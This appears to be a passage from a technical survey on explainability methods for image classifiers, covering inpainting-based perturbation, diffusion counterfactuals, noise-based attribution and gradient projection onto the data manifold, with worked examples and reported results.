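All of these methods have another source of smoothness besides the in-fill. In prediction difference analysis, each pixel is covered by 100 windows and shares 90 of them with an adjacent pixel, so the two scores have to be similar. When Zintgraf and colleagues shrank the window to a single pixel, the classifier still reacted measurably, but the map became hard to read. They recommend larger windows partly because the maps look smoother.

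For a 224 by 224 photograph, FIDO normally learns a 56 by 56 grid of probabilities and enlarges it, so each entry covers a 4 by 4 block of pixels. It also adds a small total variation penalty. Chang and colleagues varied the grid size with that penalty switched off. Finer grids produced more stray marks, especially with a mean-colour fill. Some marks remained outside the object even with the GAN inpainter, so the inpainter reduces the need for a coarse grid but doesn't remove it. They chose the 56 by 56 grid to suppress these marks while keeping some detail.

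Agarwal and Nguyen's optimised mask is coarser still, with 28 by 28 entries that each cover 8 by 8 pixels. They reran it on grids of 56 by 56 and 112 by 112 and compared the maps. Structural similarity was 0.479 with the inpainter and 0.476 with blur, so the fine structure depended on the grid in both cases, and the in-fill alone did not determine the shape of the regions. Rank correlation was higher with the inpainter, at 0.698 compared with 0.522 for blur. An inpainter seems to make the broad ranking of regions more stable, but much of the map's appearance still depends on the grid.

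Neither paper reports a noise measure such as total variation for every combination of grid and fill, which would settle the matter.

### In-fills that redraw the object

An inpainter can restore an object that the mask was meant to remove. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) found this in *Inpainting Insights* when they replaced DeepFill in LIME with LaMa, a newer inpainter that produces more convincing images. Superpixels often leave a thin rim of the object outside the mask. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa redrew all three from this rim, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels covered the rim, so LaMa filled in background instead and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. A better inpainter can make this problem worse because it can redraw an object from a smaller visible part.

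They called the combination of LaMa and wider masks LILI. To check realism, they used the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure that compares the features an Inception network extracts from real and altered photographs. Lower is better. LILI scored 6.7, LIME with mean colours 30.5, and LIME with DeepFill 56.5. By this measure, the DeepFill images were less realistic than images with flat patches of colour, which raises doubts about whether realism explains the gains in Agarwal and Nguyen's study. LILI's low distance also does not show that it removed the masked content, since an inpainter that copied the original photograph back into every hole would score zero.

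On 100 ImageNet photographs, the mean saliency metric (lower is better) was −1.63 for LIME and −1.77 for LILI without widened masks. Widening the masks by 3 pixels gave LILI its best score, −1.82, but widening them by 8 pixels gave only −1.69. Widening corrects one error but introduces another, because wider masks cut into neighbouring superpixels. These differences are small compared with the variation between typical photographs, whose scores differ by more than 1.

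Lindl and colleagues found that inpainting made LIME less stable, contradicting Agarwal and Nguyen. They measured how well the ranking of the top ten superpixels agreed between runs, where 1 is complete agreement. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, LILI 0.852 and LIME with DeepFill 0.723. They attribute this to inpainted content varying with which other superpixels are missing, whereas a superpixel's mean-colour fill is always the same. The two studies used different classifiers and measures, and Lindl and colleagues widened the masks for both inpainters, so each finding may hold in its own setting.

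The inpainter can also restore evidence unrelated to the object. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The inpainter fills masked snow with new snow, and if the dog is masked, it draws snow there too, which strengthens the evidence for "husky". Snow then receives low attribution, although the classifier relies on it.

This is not a mistake under the averaging definition, since the rest of the photograph did imply snow. But a developer checking whether the classifier relies on the background would learn more from a grey patch. Picard and colleagues also show a case where a diffusion model rebuilt nearly the same picture from two very different masks, one scattered and one structured. A test based on the classifier's response can't distinguish such masks.

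### Diffusion inpainters

Diffusion models draw better in-fills than these faster networks, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 use them, mostly to test chosen regions rather than to score every pixel. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a network that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. They outlined the seals and used Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The network then found no seals in 36 of 44 photographs. Pasting the original seals onto new backgrounds suppressed detection in only 42 of 660 images. Together, the tests suggest that the network relies on the seals rather than their surroundings.

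Replacing seals with boats was less successful. Only 20 of the 44 edits contained a plausible boat, and the network still detected a seal in half of those. Two similar-looking edits could lead to opposite results. The study fixed the random seed, so each edit is a single sample, while the averaging definition requires several.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) looks for backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained the classifier to associate with a chosen class. It uses Stable Diffusion to replace one segment of a photograph at a time and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Inpainting seems well suited to this task, since a trigger doesn't belong in the scene and a model filling in the segment from its surroundings is unlikely to redraw it.

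*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to score finished maps. The method replaces the top-ranked parts of a photograph with content that matches the classifier's second choice and checks whether the prediction switches to that class. It first averages each map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because Stable Diffusion fills isolated pixels poorly. It also replaces at most half the image, because with more space the model often just adds a second object. These limits favour maps with large regions. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first in this test, while SmoothGrad ranked first in tests with ordinary fills.

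Computing time is the other obstacle. Lindl and colleagues measured LIME at 4.4 seconds per photograph, 8.7 when using DeepFill and 12.1 when using LaMa. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days for Stable Diffusion to produce 50,000 images on one A100 processor, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that speed, the 1,000 altered copies LIME normally needs would take 2.4 hours. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues expect faster diffusion models to cut this time greatly.

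*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that using an inpainter to explain a black-box classifier adds a second black box. One useful control is to repeat the analysis with an unrelated inpainter. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), a study of models that describe pictures in words, regenerated 1,306 altered scenes with a GAN instead of a diffusion model, and its main result held. The same check would suit attribution maps, because a region that matters under only one inpainter deserves little trust.

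### Noise in place of in-fill

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, use ideas from diffusion models without any in-filling. They keep every pixel but weaken it with Gaussian noise, and let the amount of noise differ from pixel to pixel:

$$z = \sqrt{\sigma(\alpha)}\,x + \sqrt{\sigma(-\alpha)}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \alpha = \log \gamma$$

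Here $\gamma_i$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of pixel $i$, and $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. A ratio of 3 gives $0.87x + 0.5\varepsilon$, while a ratio near zero leaves almost pure noise.

A small network sets the noise levels by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f(z), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{mean}(\alpha)$$

The first term is the classifier's error on the noisy image, and the second rewards noise, so only the pixels that the classifier needs stay clear. This is an information bottleneck, in which the noisy image should keep what the classifier needs for its prediction and as little other information about the photograph as possible.

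To turn noise levels into amounts of information, Chen and colleagues use a classical result that links mutual information to denoising. Mutual information measures how much the noisy version reveals about the original. As the signal gets stronger, this information grows at half the rate of the smallest error that any denoiser could achieve:

$$\frac{dI}{d\gamma} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mmse}(\gamma), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\gamma_i} \mathrm{mmse}(\gamma')_i \, d\gamma'_i$$

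The quantity $\mathrm{mmse}$ is this minimum mean squared error, and $A_i$ is the pixel's score. For a single pixel whose values follow a bell curve with variance 1, the minimum error is $1/(1+\gamma)$ and the integral is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+\gamma)$, so a ratio of $\gamma = 3$ lets through exactly one bit. Real images have no such formula, so a second network learns to predict the noise, and its error replaces the minimum.

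The published algorithms train both networks on the one photograph they explain, which weakens the link to information theory because mutual information depends on the range of possible images. A denoiser trained on one photograph could memorise it and reach zero error at every noise level, so every pixel would score zero. In practice the score must depend partly on how well the network has memorised each pixel. The method also has no learned model of natural images, so nothing keeps the noisy images near the data manifold.

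Chen and colleagues tested the maps with a VGG16 classifier and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They started from pure noise and restored the top-ranked colour values until the classifier was 90% confident. Their method needed 2.5% of the values, about 3,800 of 150,528. The best comparison method, Input IBA, needed 13.2%, its predecessor IBA needed 16.5%, and IG needed 99.5%. Input IBA and IBA are also information-bottleneck methods.

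The test favours the new method, which optimises its maps so that the classifier still recognises the photograph under noise. IG does not optimise its maps this way, and its result of 99.5% reflects how badly VGG16 copes with noise more than it reflects the quality of IG. The gap between the bottleneck methods also nearly disappears on DiffID, where the new method scored 0.854 and Input IBA 0.841.

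## Maps from generated counterfactual images

A generative model can alter the whole photograph instead of inpainting a region chosen in advance. The method searches for the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to another class. Subtracting this counterfactual image from the photograph gives a map of the pixels that changed.

### From a counterfactual image to a map

For a photograph $x$ and a rival class $c'$, the ideal counterfactual image is

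$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x \in \mathcal{M}} d(x, \tilde x) \quad \text{such that the classifier assigns } \tilde x \text{ to } c'$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the data manifold and $d$ is a distance between images. The map is then $R_i = |x_i - x'_i|$, combined over the three colour channels. If the classifier detects smiles, $x'$ might be the same face with its mouth closed, and the map would be bright around the mouth and dark elsewhere. Some maps keep the sign of the difference, which shows whether a pixel became lighter or darker, not whether it counted for or against the class.

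The differences cluster because the pixels of a realistic image can't change independently. Closing a mouth moves the lips, hides the teeth and relaxes the cheeks, so hundreds of neighbouring pixels change together. Even with the chessboard classifier, a realistic image with a lower score would be darker over whole patches, including the pixels the classifier ignores, so a difference map violates the dummy property.

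### Why an ordinary gradient search fails

Unless the search is restricted to realistic images, following the gradient usually leads to an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged but gets a different label. This happens because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the rival class's score has a derivative of size 0.01 with respect to each of the 150,528 values. Moving every value by one brightness level, 1/255, in the direction that increases the score raises it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the other scores stay the same, a class that started with a probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.79. Nobody could see the change, and the difference map would be useless because every pixel changed by the same amount.

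A generative model restricts the search for counterfactual images to plausible changes. A penalty on the size of the change is not an adequate substitute. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) points out that a penalty favouring few changed pixels would also rule out simple global changes, such as a shift in lighting.

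### VA-GAN

Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, trained a network to produce the difference directly. Their method, VA-GAN, takes an image from a patient and outputs a map $M(x)$ that should make the image look healthy when added to it. A second network, the critic $D$, learns to give real healthy images higher values than altered ones. The two train against each other:

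$$\min_M \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{healthy}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{patient}}[D(x + M(x))] + \lambda \lVert M(x) \rVert_1$$

The last term, with $\lambda = 100$, keeps the map small. Without it, the network could turn the image of the patient's brain into an image of a different person's healthy brain.

The first test used 10,000 artificial images of blurred noise. The "patient" images also contained a square in the centre and another at the upper left or lower right. Baumgartner and colleagues compared each map with the true squares by normalised cross-correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. VA-GAN scored 0.94 and IG scored 0.36. Class activation mapping, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of a classifier, scored 0.48.

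IG's low score may not be a fault. The central square is enough to identify a patient, and IG highlighted mainly that square, probably because the classifier had learned to ignore the other one. VA-GAN found both squares because it learns how the two groups of images differ, without using a classifier. Its map would stay the same if a developer replaced the classifier, so it is not an attribution map in the sense of explaining a classifier's decision.

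The second test used brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with mild cognitive impairment. For 50 people who had progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's, Baumgartner and colleagues subtracted the earlier scan from the later one and treated the difference as the true map. The correlation with this map was 0.27 for VA-GAN and 0.13 for IG. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from these figures because the differences between scans are noisy and include ordinary ageing.

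They also tried a gradient search without a GAN, which changed the image to lower a classifier's probability of disease while penalising large or rough changes. It scored 0.06 on the artificial images and 0.11 on the scans. The penalties were no substitute for VA-GAN, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generative model, because VA-GAN also removes the classifier.

### DiME and ACE

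Diffusion methods keep the classifier in the search. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, partly covers the photograph in noise, up to step 60 of 200. A diffusion model then removes the noise while the gradient of a loss $L$ steers each step:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\nabla_{z_t} L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\big), \qquad L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}} + \eta L_1$$

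Here $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model predicts for the next, less noisy image. $L_{\text{class}}$ falls as the probability of the rival class rises. The other two terms keep the result close to the photograph, one by comparing visual features and the other by comparing pixels.

The classifier was trained on clean images, so it gives poor gradients on noisy ones. At every step, DiME therefore finishes the denoising separately to get a clean image, computes the gradient there and rescales it for the noisy image. On a small set of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, this changed the predicted class for 97.9% of images, compared with only 19.7% when using the gradient at the noisy image. The extra denoising adds a lot of computation, and one explanation takes about 1,800 passes through the diffusion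 model.

The same team's next method, ACE, turns adversarial attacks into visible changes. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, pass the image through a filter $F_\tau$ before the classifier sees it. The filter adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to remove it. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{class}}(F_\tau(x'); c') + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

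Fine adversarial patterns disappear in the filter, so the attack has to make larger, more meaningful changes that survive it.

The filter also alters details unrelated to the target class, such as the hair when the target is a smile. ACE therefore computes the difference between the new image and the original, widens the changed areas and applies a threshold to obtain a mask. The diffusion model regenerates the area inside the mask, and ACE restores the original image outside it. For smiles, this second stage reduced the average number of altered facial attributes, as judged by a separate network, from 3.48 to 2.94, while the class still changed in more than 99.8% of cases. The mask is itself a map with a value of 0 or 1 for each pixel, but its smooth outline comes partly from the widening step.

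### Confining the change to a region

Another approach fixes the region first. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024), Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues argue that when a bird's head, its feathers and the branch beneath it all change at once, nobody can tell which change mattered. Their method, RCSB, draws a new image from

$$p\big(\tilde x \mid \arg\max_k f_k(\tilde x) = c',\; (1-R)\odot \tilde x = (1-R)\odot x\big)$$

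where $f_k$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$ and $R$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The second condition keeps every pixel outside the region unchanged. An inpainter related to diffusion models generates the inside, with the classifier's gradient steering it towards the rival class.

RCSB uses IG to choose the region. It divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute attributions in each and keeps the highest-ranked cells. The best results came from cells of 4 by 4 pixels, with the kept cells covering 10% of the image. The generative model redraws only this region, so IG and the grid limit where the difference map can be bright.

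Sobieski and colleagues also assigned irregular masks to images at random, without regard to the classifier. Edits within masks covering 10–20% of the image still changed the predicted class in 87.6% to 96.9% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. With masks covering 20–30%, the range was 92.2% to 99.6%. A change of class therefore shows that the region has enough room for evidence of the rival class, not that the original decision relied on the region. In one example, adding a tiger's colouring to either a cat's paws or its snout changed the label to "tiger".

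*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) updates the region at every denoising step instead of fixing it in advance. The mask keeps the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients and then widens them with a 5 by 5 window, so an isolated pixel becomes a block of 25. The method estimates the clean image in one step instead of denoising repeatedly as DiME does, which makes it over 30 times faster.

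Their tests on smiles separate the effect of the mask from that of the diffusion model. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. With strong guidance and no mask, the method changed the class every time, but the FID was 15.94 and the images had visible artefacts. A fixed mask reduced the FID to 4.21, and the changing mask reduced it to 0.71. All three versions used the same diffusion model, so the improvement came from restricting where it could make changes.

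### Searching in latent space

Goldwasser and Hooker avoid masks by searching over latent codes. They find a code $z$ from which the generator $G$ reproduces the photograph, then repeat the step

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

until the classifier's output $f$ reaches a chosen target. Every image along the way comes from the generator, so the search should stay near the data manifold if the generator has learned it well. There is no penalty to tune, but also nothing that explicitly keeps the change small.

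They describe the result with attribute scores as well as images. For each labelled attribute $a$, such as lipstick or glasses, a simple model $g_a$ predicts its presence, and the score is

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

For example, if the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the score is −0.7. In scores averaged over 100 faces, a "young" prediction was associated with make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows. These scores can describe a change that is hard to locate in a pixel map, but only for labelled attributes. One counterfactual image for perceived gender had much shorter hair, but no score measured this because CelebA has no label for hair length.

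The method also depends on how well the generator reproduces the original face. Goldwasser and Hooker show reconstructions with the wrong profile, eyes or hair before the search begins. They didn't compare their counterfactuals with a wide range of other methods, since their main aim was ease of use.

### Three readings of a difference

A pixel may be bright in a difference map because the classifier uses it, because the generator has learned that the pixel usually changes along with something the classifier uses, or because the generator failed to reproduce it.

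Regenerating the image without changing its class can identify the last of these. With a latent code $z$ for the photograph and $z'$ for the counterfactual image, the difference splits exactly into two parts:

$$x' - x = \underbrace{G(z') - G(z)}_{\text{change made by the search}} + \underbrace{G(z) - x}_{\text{reconstruction error}}$$

If a pixel has the value 0.60 in the photograph, 0.52 in the reconstruction and 0.50 in the counterfactual image, the ordinary map, which compares the photograph with the counterfactual, shows a change of 0.10. But 0.08 of that is reconstruction error, and the search changed the pixel by only 0.02. A better map therefore compares the reconstruction with the counterfactual. For a diffusion model, both images should use the same random noise, or chance differences will appear in the map.

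The first DiME paper includes a similar control, in which Jeanneret and colleagues added noise to faces and removed it without any guidance. The class changed for 8.6% of the images. Among these, the average pixel distance from the original was 0.0492, compared with 0.0430 for DiME's successful counterfactuals. Regeneration alone can therefore alter an image as much as a counterfactual search does. These figures can't be used to work out how much of a DiME map is reconstruction error, because the unguided version also lacked the two terms that keep DiME close to the photograph. Removing only the classification term would be a cleaner test.

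*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparable control for classifiers of scanned documents. Guidance from such a classifier often alters the whole page, because fonts and layout affect the decision. The method goes through the generated page patch by patch, restores the original content wherever the change isn't needed to get the rival class, and then computes the difference map. This can remove both reconstruction errors and unnecessary accompanying changes. But if either of two changes would be enough, the method may undo one of them, and the map will miss it.

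Accompanying changes are harder to rule out because they look like changes to features the classifier uses. ACE's counterfactuals for smiles included higher cheekbones and redder cheeks, which a generator might add only because smiling people have them. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore tested the classifier on new photographs. It labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. In another test, a frown changed a person's label from "young" to "old". The classifier did respond to these features, at least in the few cases tested.

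DiME's first paper proposed a measure called correlation difference for such changes. It compares how attributes change together in the counterfactuals with how their labels correlate in the data:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \left| c_{qa} - c^M_{qa} \right|$$

Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and attribute $a$ in the labels, and $c^M_{qa}$ is the correlation between their changes. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced this measure because counting changed attributes penalises a method for revealing a spurious correlation. But the measure compares the counterfactuals with the dataset, so a generator that reproduces the correlations in its training photographs can score well even if the classifier doesn't use those correlations.

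### GANMEX and the baseline image for IG

GANMEX deals with accompanying changes by using the counterfactual image as the baseline image for IG instead of subtracting it from the photograph. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, look for an image that is close to the photograph, realistic and in the rival class:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\; \lVert x - \tilde x \rVert - \log R(\tilde x) - \log P_{c'}(\tilde x)$$

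where $R$ is the probability that the image is real and $P_{c'}$ is the classifier's probability for the rival class. They train a GAN that translates images between classes, with the classifier under study as a fixed part of the training.

IG keeps the dummy property with this baseline image, so a pixel that the generator changed but the classifier never uses gets zero attribution. Reconstruction errors can receive attribution only where the classifier responds to them.

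Completeness also holds. Suppose a handwritten digit scores 9 for "zero" and 2 for "six", and its counterfactual image scores 3 and 8. If IG explains the difference between the two scores, the pixel attributions sum to 7 − (−5) = 12, the shift from favouring "six" to favouring "zero". The map therefore explains why the classifier chose "zero" rather than "six". Shih and colleagues argue that with an all-zero baseline, the score for "six" probably stays near zero along the whole path, so the map is about the same whichever rival class the user chooses.

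One test of these maps uses images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. The map should highlight whichever part differs between two classes, the object or the scene. The measure divides the average attribution on the shared part by the average on the part that differs, so lower is better.

| Baseline image for IG | Attribution on shared part ÷ part that differs |
|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.591 |
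| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.852 |
| Average over random training images of the rival class | 0.846 |
| GANMEX | 0.747 |

GANMEX has the best score, but real images of the rival class achieve all but about 0.10 of its total reduction of 0.844, so the choice of a rival class matters more here than the generative model.

The generated baseline also has to depend on the classifier. In the randomisation test on handwritten digits, maps made with GANMEX changed as the classifier's weights became random, whereas IG with an all-zero baseline still showed the digit. When Shih and colleagues trained the GAN with its own class discriminator instead of the classifier under study, the maps hardly changed. GANMEX passed this test partly because its baseline image changed too, and the same confound affects the flow methods discussed later.

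Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, create a counterfactual baseline image without a generative model. They take a reference photograph $x_r$ from another class and use gradient descent to find a change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \tilde f(x + \delta) - \tilde f(x_r) \rVert^2$$

where $\tilde f$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. IG then follows the path of this search in reverse. Zhuo and Ge found the maps less noisy and more complete than those of IG and Guided IG. Nothing keeps the baseline image realistic, so a cleaner map doesn't require a realistic counterfactual.

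### Comparison with gradient maps

The usual measures for counterfactuals are computed on generated images, so they can't be applied to gradient maps. FID measures how realistic these images are, and the flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes as intended. The table shows results that Guo and colleagues collected for smiles on CelebA and for zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses) on ImageNet. The ACE results are for the version with an $L_1$ distance.

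| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: attributes changed | Smile: flip rate | Zebra–sorrel: FID | Zebra–sorrel: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 3.72 | 97.2% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| ACE | 1.27 | 2.94 | 97.6% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 2.24 | 99.8% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 2.78 | 100.0% | 32.5 | 99.7% |

All four methods work on smiles, which involve a small part of an aligned face. Turning a zebra into a horse is much harder, and DiME never succeeded. RCSB and MaskDiME, which restrict changes to a region, did far better than the older methods.

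However, these numbers are weak evidence of faithfulness. An adversarial example can also flip the class every time, and FID improves when most of the pixels stay the same. To reduce this bias, Jeanneret and colleagues also compared counterfactuals with a separate set of photographs. On this version of FID, MaskDiME scored 3.29 for smiles and ACE scored 3.97, so MaskDiME was about 17% lower, compared with 44% lower on the ordinary FID. Sparsity and realism can also conflict. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, Ha and Bender (2025) studied networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, and found that changes in pixel space were sparser but looked worse than changes in latent space. They also cite evidence that people prefer meaningful changes to minimal ones.

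Gradient maps can also become region-like without a generated image. When Sobieski and colleagues kept the top 5% of pixels in an IG map of a squirrel, the selection was scattered. When they summed the attributions within cells of 16 by 16 pixels and kept the same area, they selected only the squirrel's head. RCSB does this before the generative model produces an image. MaskDiME's regions also start from gradients, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on datasets with many classes, such as ImageNet.

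## Aligning gradients with the ways real images vary

A generative model can also clean the gradient without changing the image. The map then shows only the part of the gradient that lies in the tangent space of the data manifold, meaning the directions in which real images vary. Training the classifier differently can have a similar effect without a generative model.

### Estimating the tangent space with a decoder

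An autoencoder's decoder gives an estimate of the tangent space, the directions of small realistic change to a photograph. Suppose the decoder $g$ turns a latent code $z$ of $k$ numbers into an image of $d$ pixel values. A slight change to one number in the code moves the image in one direction, and a change to another number moves it in another. These $k$ directions are the columns of the matrix $J = \partial g / \partial z$, which backpropagation can compute. Together they span the estimated tangent space. If no column is a combination of the others, the part of a map $E$ that lies in this space is

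$$PE, \qquad P = J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$$

The remainder, $E - PE$, is at right angles to every realistic direction.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2023) measures alignment by the ratio $\lVert PE \rVert / \lVert E \rVert$, which runs from 0 to 1. A random map has a ratio of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.1 with 10 latent numbers and 1,024 pixels, so only a clearly higher value shows any relation to the data. The code also has to be short, because if $k$ equalled $d$, every direction would count as realistic and every map would score 1. This requirement rules out many of the best image generators.

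### Projection with two pixels

Suppose every real image has two equal pixels, $x_1 = x_2$, and the classifier's score is simply $x_1$. The raw gradient is (1, 0). A decoder for these images is $g(z) = (z, z)$, so

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

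The projected map is perfectly smooth, but the projection has moved half the credit to a pixel the classifier never uses, which violates the dummy property. Whether that is an error depends on whether the map should describe the classifier alone or the classifier together with the data.

Like the smoothed map of two neighbouring pixels described earlier, the projected map correctly predicts the effect of changing both pixels together but is wrong about the effect of changing either one alone. Projection also hides differences between classifiers. The scores $x_2$ and $5x_1 - 4x_2$ both lead to the same projected map, (0.5, 0.5), because they equal $x_1$ on every real image. A developer could not tell from this map that the classifier with score $5x_1 - 4x_2$ reacts strongly to a change in a single pixel.

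### How well ordinary maps align

Bordt and colleagues made their own images so that they would know the tangent space exactly. They trained a VAE on handwritten digits, generated new digits from random codes and labelled them with an auxiliary classifier. Each image in this dataset, MNIST32, has 1,024 pixels and is generated from 10 latent numbers. A short code cannot generate some data convincingly, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs, so for these they passed the real images through an autoencoder and used the reconstructions with the original labels. The other datasets were enlarged digits, handwritten letters, chest X-rays and retina photographs. They then trained a classifier on the generated or reconstructed images and measured how well its maps aligned with the tangent space.

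The raw gradient was better aligned than a random map on all six datasets, but less well aligned than IG, SmoothGrad and gradient times input. SmoothGrad on MNIST32 may be an exception, as the longer 2022 version of *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* mentions that it brought no improvement there. Gradient times input was the best aligned on MNIST32 and CIFAR-10, and SmoothGrad was the best aligned on the letters and both medical datasets. On MNIST32 the mean ratio was 0.31 for the raw gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input. A ratio of 0.31 means about 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space, so projecting the gradient onto that space would remove most of it.

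Some of this alignment probably comes from the input image itself. Gradient times input and IG from a black baseline assign zero attribution to the black background of a digit, where realistic changes are rare. SmoothGrad doesn't have this bias, so its gains must come from averaging the classifier's gradients.

Bordt and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps. In one comparison, they split maps of digits into the parts inside and outside the tangent space. Participants judged the inside part more structured in 580 of 600 trials and never chose the outside part. When shown two maps of the same digit, participants preferred the one with the higher ratio by 315 to 143. These results support the claim that aligned maps look better, but they do not test whether the maps describe the classifier.

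In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues ranked the pixels of MNIST32 by how closely each one's direction fits the tangent space, without using the classifier. This ranking beat every attribution method they tried in the ROAR retraining test. It works on digits because nearly everything that varies in such an image is part of the digit, and they point out that it would fail on images with irrelevant objects. They also note that a random direction within the tangent space gives a structured map with no connection to the classifier. They therefore consider alignment with the tangent space necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

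### Why accuracy does not guarantee alignment

High test accuracy does not guarantee aligned gradients, because it depends only on the scores of real images. In the two-pixel example, the score $x_1 + 100(x_1 - x_2)$ equals $x_1$ whenever the pixels are equal, so it classifies every real image just as $x_1$ does, but its gradient is (101, −100).

Ordinary training can produce such classifiers. Bordt and colleagues constructed a dataset on which a network makes no test errors, although its gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49% of the images and at right angles to it for more than another 49%. The network in their proof separates the classes by the widest possible margin, which is the kind of solution theory predicts for very wide two-layer networks. They also trained a two-layer network on a similar problem and saw the same split.

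The dataset is artificial, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens with photographs. The training curves for MNIST32 are more worrying in practice, because alignment began at the random level, rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

### FreeMCG

A decoder with a short code can't represent ImageNet photographs well. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model instead. Its method, FreeMCG, approximates a projected gradient using only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the classifier's weights are secret.

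The method first makes many realistic variants of the photograph. It adds noise $\varepsilon$ at level $t$ and has the diffusion model estimate the clean image in a single step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad x^{(k)} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the photograph survives, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Kim and colleagues make 100 variants at each of seven noise levels, because light noise changes fine detail and heavy noise changes larger structures. The classifier then produces a list of class scores $f(x^{(k)})$ for every variant, and the map is

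$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(x^{(k)} - \bar x\right)\left(f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f\right)^\top (e_c - p)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar f$ are averages over the $K$ variants, $p$ is the list of class probabilities for the photograph, and $e_c$ is 1 for the class being explained and 0 for the others. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights $e_c - p$ for the top class are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. A pixel scores highly if it tends to be brighter in the variants where the class does well against its rivals. The method averages the three colour channels and displays the magnitude.

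This is a covariance, and for small variations it approximates

$$R \approx C\,\nabla \log P_c(x)$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the variants' pixels. If the variants all lie on a flat piece of the data manifold, $C$ removes every direction outside the tangent space. It doesn't treat the remaining directions equally, as a true projection would, but stretches each by how much the variants differ along it. A part of the photograph that the diffusion model redraws freely can therefore get more credit than a part it always redraws the same way.

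In the two-pixel example, the variants (1, 1) and (3, 3) have scores of 1 and 3. Without the class weights, each pixel has a covariance of 1 with the score, so the map is (1, 1). The unused pixel gets as much credit as the used one because the two always change together.

The approximation relies on conditions that hold only loosely. The variants should be close together, but at the heaviest noise level (700 steps out of 1,000), a one-step estimate is a blurry average. The proof also assumes that the classifier's second derivatives are bounded, which isn't true where a ReLU network's gradient changes abruptly.

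### How well FreeMCG works

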